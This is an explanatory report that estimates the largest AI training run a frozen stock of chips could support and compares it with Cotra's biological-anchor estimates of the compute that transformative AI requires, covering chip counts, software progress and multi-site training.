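# Would a freeze on AI chips keep training runs below what transformative AI requires?

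## What a chip freeze would fix, and what it must be compared with

An AI chip freeze is a halt in the supply of new AI processors. A war that wrecks the factories would cause one, and so would a treaty that closes them. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and they would limit how much computation a developer could use to train a single model. Whether that limit would stop anyone from building AI that transforms the economy depends on how much computation such a system needs and how fast better software reduces that amount.

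### Training runs and the chips that carry them

A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working model. The network starts with random numerical settings. The computer feeds it data, measures its errors, adjusts the settings slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Large language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers track its progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text held back from training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes this second stage as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants, among other things. Both stages use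 chip time, so an estimate that covers only pretraining understates the size of the run.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. At that speed, one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and a thousand perform about 8.5 × 10^24 in a hundred days. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

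AI chips from different companies differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their peak speed. This conversion ignores other differences between chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. An H800 therefore counts as one H100-equivalent but does less useful work in a large training run.

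AI companies use their chips for the final training runs of models, for experiments to decide which ideas go into those runs, and for serving users (inference). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research and development, which covers both training and experiments. Final runs take a surprisingly small share of research and development. Denain and Wu put them at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of actual FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

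This division matters for a freeze in two ways. A company that trains its largest model on a small part of its chips could train a bigger one without buying more. And much of the better software comes from experiments, so chips moved from experiments to the final run no longer help improve the method.

### Why supply could stop

A few companies dominate AI chip production. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designs them, are made by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), and most of its plants for making them are in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). China claims the island. *TSMC Risk*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, notes that Chinese missiles could destroy the plants without an invasion, and that chips made at TSMC's Arizona factory go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Replacing lost capacity would be slow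 because a new plant takes two to four years and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Earlier in the supply chain, three companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments can also restrict part of the supply through regulation. In November 2026, TSMC moved to halt some advanced orders from Chinese customers who lacked American export licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

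### Level and growth

A freeze stops the stock of chips from growing but does not shrink it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. Part of that growth came from more chips and part from better ones, since performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. A freeze ends both kinds of growth, but the remaining stock is very large. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reckons that a lab could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once with one million of them.

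A fixed world total would not fix any one company's share. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. The rest served recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and other kinds of model, among other uses. Companies already rent chips from each other in bulk. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Under a freeze, the leading developers could keep growing for some time by outbidding other users, until they reached the limit of the world's stock.

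Old chips would also stay useful for longer. Epoch AI found that a leading chip drops out of frontier training a median of 3.9 years after release, because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. Developers would no longer have that reason to retire old chips if there were no newer ones to buy.

Software can still improve. Researchers find more efficient training methods and assemble better data, so the same capability needs less computation each year. The algorithmic multiplier measures this reduction. If a model that once took 100 units of computation now takes 10, the multiplier is 10. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall when the growth of computing slows, partly because companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing. But Epoch AI is describing a slowdown in which chips keep improving, which is a milder case than a freeze. Only the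 point about research on fixed hardware applies to a freeze, and how far it applies is the most uncertain part of the whole estimate.

### Transformative AI, and dangers that may come earlier

Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the term "transformative AI" its usual meaning. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer definition in the same essay lists three ways to qualify:

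- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of human workers;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI that drives a transition of that size by itself.

The definition is based on the system's effects, whatever the system is like inside. It is looser than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, and looser still than "superintelligence", an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every field. An AI that sped up a few important sciences but failed at most other things could still count as transformative. Karnofsky later leaned towards this research-centred reading. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog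 Cold Takes, concentrates on AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance.

Estimating a training cost requires a more precise definition. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview transcript (Filan, 2021), Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra set the threshold at a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. As a proxy for the arrival of such AI, Cotra used the date when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect if many copies of it were deployed everywhere. Cotra thought the model could be superhuman at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable than a human overall.

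Cotra acknowledged that the stand-in can err in both directions. Several specialised models might together transform the economy before any single model could, in which case the true requirement would be lower than the estimate. Or suitable data and training environments might still be missing when the computation is affordable, which would delay transformative AI however many chips there were.

A danger threshold is a stated capability at which an AI system could cause or enable severe harm. It will often be lower than the transformative level, because AI has to be good at a wide range of work to speed up the whole economy tenfold, whereas one skill may be enough to help somebody build a weapon. So a freeze could keep AI below the transformative level permanently and still come too late for some of the dangers its proponents have in mind. The effect of a freeze has to be compared with each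 level separately.

### The comparison

Three quantities enter into it. The training ceiling is the largest single run, in FLOP, that the frozen stock could support in a stated time. The requirement is the FLOP that a system with the stated capability would take to train, given the software of a stated year. The algorithmic multiplier counts how much better the software has become since that year. The capability is within reach when

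**training ceiling × algorithmic multiplier ≥ requirement**

The left-hand side is the effective compute, the run's size expressed in operations of the base year's quality.

This is a simplified version of an older calculation. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's work splits the forecast into the computation needed with 2020 methods and the year in which somebody could afford it. That year depends on three trends: better algorithms, cheaper computing, and a greater willingness to spend. A freeze stops the second trend and limits the third, because a developer can spend more only until it has all the existing chips. Past that point, further progress would have to come from better algorithms.

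*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) states the requirement for transformative AI in terms of 2020 methods, so the multiplier used with it must include all gains in methods since 2020, including those made before the freeze. Comparing 2026 chips directly with that requirement leaves out six years of progress and makes the freeze look more restrictive than it is.

The size of the shortfall alone doesn't determine whether a freeze would keep training runs below the requirement, as an example with invented numbers shows. On the day of the freeze, the ceiling is 1 unit and the requirement, with that day's software, is 100 units. In the first case, software improves steadily and the multiplier triples every year. In the second, the improvement fades. The multiplier triples in the first year, but each later year's growth factor is the square root of the previous year's (3, then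 about 1.7, then about 1.3). The last two columns of the table show the same two cases without a freeze, where the ceiling also triples every year.

| Years after the freeze | Frozen chips, steady software | Frozen chips, fading software | Growing chips, steady software | Growing chips, fading software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.2 | 81 | 47 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.8 | 729 | 185 |
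| 4 | 81 | 7.8 | 6,561 | 635 |
| 5 | 243 | 8.4 | 59,049 | 2,042 |

With steady software, effective compute reaches 100 after about 4.2 years on frozen chips and about 2.1 years on growing ones, so the freeze delays the capability by about two years. With fading software, the growing stock reaches 100 in about two and a half years, but effective compute on the frozen stock approaches 9 and never passes it. In this case the freeze acts as a cap, and the initial hundredfold shortfall is never closed. The two frozen columns are identical after one year, so an observer could not yet tell whether software progress was steady or fading.

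If we add a danger threshold at 5 units, the frozen stock crosses it just before the end of the second year, even if software progress fades. The same freeze therefore keeps training runs below what transformative AI requires but only delays the danger.

### The reference freeze

This report uses one reference freeze to keep the numbers comparable. In it, the supply of new AI chips stops everywhere in December 2026 and does not restart, while software research can continue. The frozen stock is every AI chip in existence on that date, including those not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. Working capacity would therefore keep rising for some months after chip production stopped.

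The freeze scenario assumes that no substitutes appear. This is stricter than losing TSMC alone, since Huawei builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. The assumption also rules out makeshift chips from older factories. Those would be poor replacements because, according to The Straits Times, the new American rules leave Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. But a real freeze would give people a strong reason to try making such chips anyway, so the assumption errs towards a tighter limit than there would be in practice.

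Smuggling is absent too. This matters little for the world as a whole, because smuggling doesn't change how many chips exist, but it would matter a great deal for a freeze aimed at one country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

Another assumption is that power shortages never idle the stock of chips. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a war that reached Taiwan's factories might well also reach power stations or fuel supplies somewhere. This assumption therefore errs the other way, making the ceiling a little too high.

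The least realistic assumption is that the freeze never ends. If it began with the destruction of chip factories, companies would start rebuilding at once. A new plant takes two to four years to build, so some supply might return before slow software progress had closed the gap between feasible training runs and what transformative AI requires. A permanent cap would require someone to keep the factories shut.

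## Calculating the largest training run a frozen stock could support

The training ceiling is the product of four numbers:

**training ceiling = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training**

### The inputs

The peak speed of an H100-equivalent depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) used to store each number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Doubling the number of bits roughly halves the speed, so the earlier figure of about 10^15 FLOP per second is the 16-bit peak.

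Calculations of this kind usually use chips' 16-bit speed. That now gives a low estimate, because the major labs widely use 8-bit formats for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Training entirely in 8 bits could in principle double every ceiling calculated below. The real gain would be smaller, since memory and network links don't speed up along with the arithmetic and some steps of training need higher precision. There is little more to gain from smaller formats, since Epoch AI sees hardly any room to go below the 8 or 4 bits now in use.

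Chips run below their peak speed during training partly because they spend time waiting, including for restarts after faults. The share of peak speed they achieve is often called utilisation. It is usually assumed to be 40% for a large language model, though 30% and 50% are both plausible. The run is usually assumed to last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

With these values, one H100-equivalent performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a run. Each ceiling is that figure multiplied by the number of chips.

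### Three ceilings for the end of 2025

| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Training ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 200,000 | 7 × 10^26 |
| One developer | 1.7 million | 6 × 10^27 |
| The whole world | 15 million | 5 × 10^28 |

The one-site figure was already out of date by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's records of the largest data centres, xAI's Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. By December the largest site had 470,000 H100-equivalents. It was an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, and it could have supported a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

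The developer in the table is OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this power into chips, Epoch AI divides it among Nvidia's chip models in line with Nvidia's sales, calculates how many chips of each model it could run, servers included, and adds up their speeds. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going price of renting a chip, came to 1.64 million. Google DeepMind may have had about as many, but its range is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI is unsure how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else. The median estimates are 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The choice of developer therefore changes this ceiling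 by at most a factor of three.

The world figure uses the count of "more than 15 million" H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported before the data for the last months of 2025 were complete. The later estimate of 20 million would raise the world ceiling to 7 × 10^28 FLOP. But only 12 to 16 million of those were running, so the earlier count still fairly describes what a run could have used in December 2025.

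### How Epoch AI counts chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates sales mostly from company accounts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models with the help of remarks on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. It estimates sales of Google's chips, called TPUs, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. The Amazon figure relies mainly on what Amazon itself has disclosed, and the Huawei figure on outside analysts.

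The conversion into H100-equivalents uses peak 8-bit speeds. By that measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3.

Most of the 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median. Some outside evidence suggests that the method works. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the older Hopper generation, the model gave 4.3 million, compared with Huang's figure of 4 million.

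Individual estimates can be much further off. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after switching to a number Amazon had disclosed. Because a Trainium2 has only about two-thirds of an H100's speed, even that error amounted to less than 4% of the world total.

The count covers chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running. This suits the reference freeze, which includes uninstalled chips. The count omits some smaller makers and does not subtract retired chips. Ignoring retirements hardly matters while sales grow quickly, because old chips are a small part of the total, but it would matter more each year after a freeze.

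### The stock in December 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate comes from fitting a trend to the capacity sold each quarter, which would grow at the same rate as the total stock if growth were steadily exponential. But growth has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The slower rate is the better guide to 2026.

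Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. All companies together therefore sold about 4.5 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the four quarters of 2026 will add 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million, or about 33 million in all. Adding the 20 million sold before 2026 brings the stock to about 53 million at the end of the year.

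Two other figures suggest that this is about right. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million. The same page reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August. If Google still had its late-2025 share of 22% of sales, the world total for those three months was about 9 million, somewhat above the 8 million that the projection implies. Both checks depend on Epoch AI's earlier counts, so the usual error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction still applies. The stock could be anywhere from 35 million to 80 million, so a round 50 million is precise enough.

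The largest single site in late 2026 is xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's data centre records projected that it would hold 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July. A November estimate implies a similar figure of about 1.2 million, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* rates a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2 and its *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were each due to reach about a million by November.

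OpenAI's power supply is again the best evidence of how much computing power one developer could have. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1.9. Newer chips do more work per watt, so this implies about four times the computing power, or 7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's budget implies a similar increase, because the company planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026 and a dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing each year. Seven million H100-equivalents would be 14% of the world's stock, about the same share as a year earlier.

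These are the ceilings for the reference freeze:

| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents, December 2026 | Ceiling at 16 bits (FLOP) | Ceiling at 8 bits (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^27 |
| One developer | 7 million | 2.4 × 10^28 | 4.8 × 10^28 |
| The whole world | 50 million | 1.7 × 10^29 | 3.5 × 10^29 |

Another year of 2.5-fold growth in sales would add more than 80 million H100-equivalents, so a freeze would prevent more computing power in its first year than it left in place. A stock frozen in December would also contain relatively few of Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recently begun shipping them but had booked no sales of them by July.

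### Why nobody could use the whole stock

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, but no single company owns nearly all of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If their share stayed the same and they pooled all their chips, they could support a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. They are unlikely to do this by choice, because they compete with each other and have contracts with thousands of customers.

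A government might force them to. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American emergency programme could therefore, in principle, reach most of the world ceiling. A Chinese programme would have about 5 million H100-equivalents and a ceiling of 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is lower than OpenAI's.

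Most of the chips are also needed for other work. Diverting them all to a training run for 100 days would cut off OpenAI's roughly one billion users and shut down many other services whose revenue pays for the chips.

The stock also mixes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which need different software and work at different speeds. When all the chips in a run have to finish a step before any can start the next, the fast ones sit idle until the slow ones finish. A run using every make of chip would probably fall well short of 40% utilisation.

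No 100-day run at 16 bits and 40% utilisation could therefore exceed the world figure. The developer figure is more realistic, although it also depends on linking many sites.

### Training across several sites

OpenAI's 7 million H100-equivalents are spread across many sites. Epoch AI's data centre records for late 2026 include about 1.0 million at Abilene, 740,000 at a Microsoft site in Atlanta and 450,000 at another in Wisconsin. OpenAI shares the last two with Microsoft. Together, the three sites could support a training run of 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about a third of the developer ceiling. The rest would have to come from smaller sites.

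In the simplest way of training across sites, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own portion of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their updates to the model's parameters, and each applies the average to its copy. How much this slows training depends on how long the exchange takes compared with the computing.

Suppose the model has two trillion settings and the correction to each takes 16 bits. Every site then has to send 32 trillion bits per step, which takes about 0.6 seconds on a link that carries 51.2 trillion bits per second. If each step involves 30 seconds of computing, the chips sit idle 2% of the time. On a link a tenth as fast, the exchange takes about six seconds and the chips sit idle 17% of the time. Distance matters much less than capacity, because a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about a hundredth of a second. Developers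 can reduce the traffic by letting each site take many steps between exchanges, but the copies of the model then diverge, and the model may learn less from each operation.

The model and step time in this example are invented, but the faster link speed is that of a real Broadcom networking chip. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth Into 2026 and Beyond* describes the chip, which is built to connect more than 200,000 computing nodes across several data centres. Its existence shows that suppliers expect customers for this kind of system, but it is weak evidence of how efficient the training would be.

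Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article on a vendor's blog, describes a network in China that links 40 cities and went into operation in December 2025, with a claimed efficiency of 98% of that of a single data centre. This figure is close to the favourable case above, but it is weak evidence for a run on millions of chips. Chinese sites are also small by American standards, so the network connects much less computing power than a similar American one would.

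Even a loss of 17% would change the developer ceiling less than the choice between 8 and 16 bits does. The training method may set a harder limit, because more chips can work at the same time only if each step contains more data, and beyond a certain amount, adding data to a step improves the model very little. This would most affect a run on all the world's chips.

Developers might avoid part of the problem by moving chips. Meta's planned Hyperion site is due to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. After a freeze, Meta could fill it with existing chips from elsewhere. If the building and its power supply were finished on schedule, this would raise the one-site ceiling to 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

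### Chip failures and retirement

A frozen stock shrinks at a rate that depends on why chips leave service. Epoch AI's methodology puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. About 33 million of the projected 53 million H100-equivalents date from 2026. If every chip lasted exactly six years, only those 33 million would still be working at the end of 2031, five years into the freeze. If every chip lasted exactly three years, the entire stock would be gone by the end of 2029.

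The second case is very unlikely. With no newer chips to buy, owners would keep the old ones until they broke, and would probably take broken servers apart for spares. Power supplies, fans and cables would still be on sale. The world ceiling would then depend on how quickly chips fail beyond repair. The table shows the ceiling at several assumed failure rates.

| Chips lost per year | Stock left after five years | World ceiling after five years (FLOP) |
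|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 59% | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 20% | 33% | 5.7 × 10^28 |

Losses like these barely matter if software keeps improving quickly. In the earlier example with steady software progress, losing a quarter of the chips sets the developer back by about three months. The losses matter much more if software progress fades. With 10% of the chips failing each year, effective compute in the fading version of the example peaks at about 5 units in the fourth year and then declines, instead of approaching 9. The danger threshold in that example was also 5 units, so attrition alone could determine whether a developer ever reached it. A developer who expected this would have a reason to start its largest run early.

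Failures also interrupt runs. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so an all-Blackwell fleet of 7 million H100-equivalents would contain 2.8 million chips. If 5% failed permanently each year, the fleet would lose a chip about every four minutes, and there would be temporary faults as well. A run of that size could not stop and restart after every failure. Its software would have to continue training without the missing chips, which would probably reduce utilisation below 40%.

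### Run length and the share given to training

The developer ceiling assumes OpenAI uses its whole fleet for one run lasting 100 days. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their usual values.

| Input | Lower value | Ceiling (FLOP) | Higher value | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the fleet | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10^28 | 10.5 million | 3.6 × 10^28 |
| Share of peak achieved | 30% | 1.8 × 10^28 | 50% | 3.0 × 10^28 |
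| Share of the fleet in the run | 10% | 2.4 × 10^27 | 50% | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Length of the run | 30 days | 7.3 × 10^27 | 365 days | 8.8 × 10^28 |

The developer's decisions about what share of the chips to use and how long to train can change the result by a factor of ten or more, whereas uncertainty about the number of chips or their utilisation changes it by less than a factor of two.

Current training runs are far smaller than the largest run that existing chips could support. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If research uses half of the fleet, all the final runs in a year take about 5% of the fleet's computing, equal to 18 days of using every chip. This is a rough figure because the 9.6% and the one-half share come from different years. A 100-day run on every chip would use more than five times as much computing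 as all of a year's final runs combined. A freeze would not remove this room for growth, but a developer that used it would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for more than three months.

A freeze would also make longer runs more attractive, because developers would gain less by waiting for better chips. A developer who starts a run commits to the chips and methods available at the time. Suppose the developer wants the most effective compute by a fixed deadline, and chips and software together improve g-fold a year. If the run takes up the last L years before the deadline, its effective compute is proportional to L × g^(−L), since each extra year of running means starting with chips and methods that are g times worse. This is largest when L = 1/ln g.

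If chips and software each improve threefold a year, as in the growing case of the earlier example, g is 9 and the best length is 166 days. A freeze removes the improvement in chips, so g falls to 3, the best length doubles to 332 days, and the ceiling is 3.3 times the 100-day figure. If software improved by only 30% a year, the best length would be 3.8 years, and the developer ceiling, before any chip failures, would be 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP. Few companies would wait that long for a model, and the trade-off would be somewhat different for a developer that could update its methods partway through. But the slower software improves, the less a developer loses by starting early and running for longer, so longer runs could make up for part of the reduction in chips under a freeze.

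## Estimating the requirement from biology

Nobody can measure how much training compute transformative AI requires until somebody has trained it. In a 2020 draft, Cotra estimates the requirement from biology, because brains are the only known example of general intelligence.

Cotra made six estimates, called anchors, of the FLOP needed to train a single transformative model. Each starts from a biological quantity, such as the number of operations a human brain performs as a person grows up. All assume the methods of 2020 and allow researchers two to five years to design the model. Cotra (2022) reports in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the anchors, combined with forecasts of spending, chip prices and software, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

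### How much the brain computes

The brain's speed in FLOP per second means the speed of a computer that could match what the brain does, since the brain itself does no floating-point arithmetic. Joseph Carlsmith investigated how fast that computer would need to be for Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and trying four methods. He gives most weight to a method that models the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance, according to the summary *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*.

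A rough version of that method starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs one or a few operations to imitate each signal, it has to run at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, which is Cotra's central estimate.

One H100 has about the same peak speed, so the arithmetic of running a brain-sized model is affordable. Training the model is the expensive part. Carlsmith is pessimistic about how robust any such figure can be, given how little neuroscientists know. Errors in the figure grow when it is used to estimate training requirements, because a model that performs more operations per second usually has more parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and so needs more data. Cotra estimates that a tenfold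 error in the model's operations per second becomes roughly a hundredfold error in the computation needed for training.

### Working out a neural-network anchor

Three of the anchors assume a neural network built like those of 2020 and scaled up to the size of a brain. They share one formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × D**

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of activity at human speed. H, the horizon, is the number of subjective seconds the model must run to produce one data point. D is the number of data points. The calculation below uses the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra considered the most likely of the six.

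1. **Speed.** Cotra sets F at 10^16, ten times the brain's speed, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain's.
2. **Parameters.** Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, so each parameter would account for 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second. Cotra uses about 30. Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.
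3. **Data.** Cotra assumes that D = K × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. An example in the draft uses 1,700 for K. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, D comes to about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.
4. **Horizon.** The medium range runs from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.
5. **Total.** Multiplying 10^16 by 32,000 and by 6.5 × 10^14 gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

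Cotra's own median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower. The full calculation uses a wide probability distribution for each input, so the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the draft's median data requirement as 22 trillion points, which would lower the total to 7 × 10^33. Cotra's median lies between the two results, as it does for the other two horizons.

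The rule for data has also changed since 2020. Chinchilla, a 2022 study, found that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to their 0.8th power. Another commenter puts the best ratio at about 30 data points per parameter, which would make the total in the example 14 times larger. Cotra accepted that the Chinchilla finding meant more data would be needed. But the finding can raise the compute requirement only if the model has to be brain-sized. As a third commenter objected, the old recipe still works as well as before, so finding a better one cannot increase the compute needed for a given level of performance. The objection is sound, and it shows how much the estimate depends on fixing the model's size in advance.

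### How long the horizon has to be

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately, but a model learning to run a company might have to act for years before anyone knew whether its decisions were good. Those years would supply a single data point. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the neural-network anchors and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

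The case for a long horizon starts from how much experience neural networks need to learn. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of simulated play, while human professionals need a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person, because it would face jobs and research problems that its training data did not cover. Animals acquired that ability through selection over generations lasting months or years. To train a model to learn that quickly, developers might have to let many versions learn something for months and see which learned best.

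There are several ways around this. People can judge each step of a long task, as adults praise a child for doing homework that will only be useful later. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Long-range skills may also be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's bot for the game Dota 2 won 20-minute games with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its superb fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

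A toy calculation in Cotra's draft shows how much the requirement depends on the mix of skills. Suppose a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Nobody knows the right value of q, and the requirement is about 150,000 times larger at 0.2 than at 0.8.

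By 2022 Cotra had moved towards shorter horizons, reasoning that the first transformative models might not have to learn quickly if models trained on large amounts of code could speed up AI research. Cotra added in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that most software projects that take people many months seem to be bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. AI agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage a project of any size together. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

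*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects horizons of both years and seconds. It argues that years seem unnecessary because people can split up most projects, and that seconds seem too short because AI agents have already mastered tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day. The argument against seconds is mistaken because an agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the experience behind each data point in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word could still complete tasks lasting hours, which would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

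### A lifetime, a genome and evolution

The anchor with the smallest compute requirement is a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because neural networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some knowledge of faces, language and physics that a network would have to learn. Cotra also drew on a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that artificial devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts.

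The lifetime anchor initially gave 10^27 FLOP, which seemed suspiciously cheap. Training AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run of that size or slightly larger could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27, which raised the anchor's median to 10^28.

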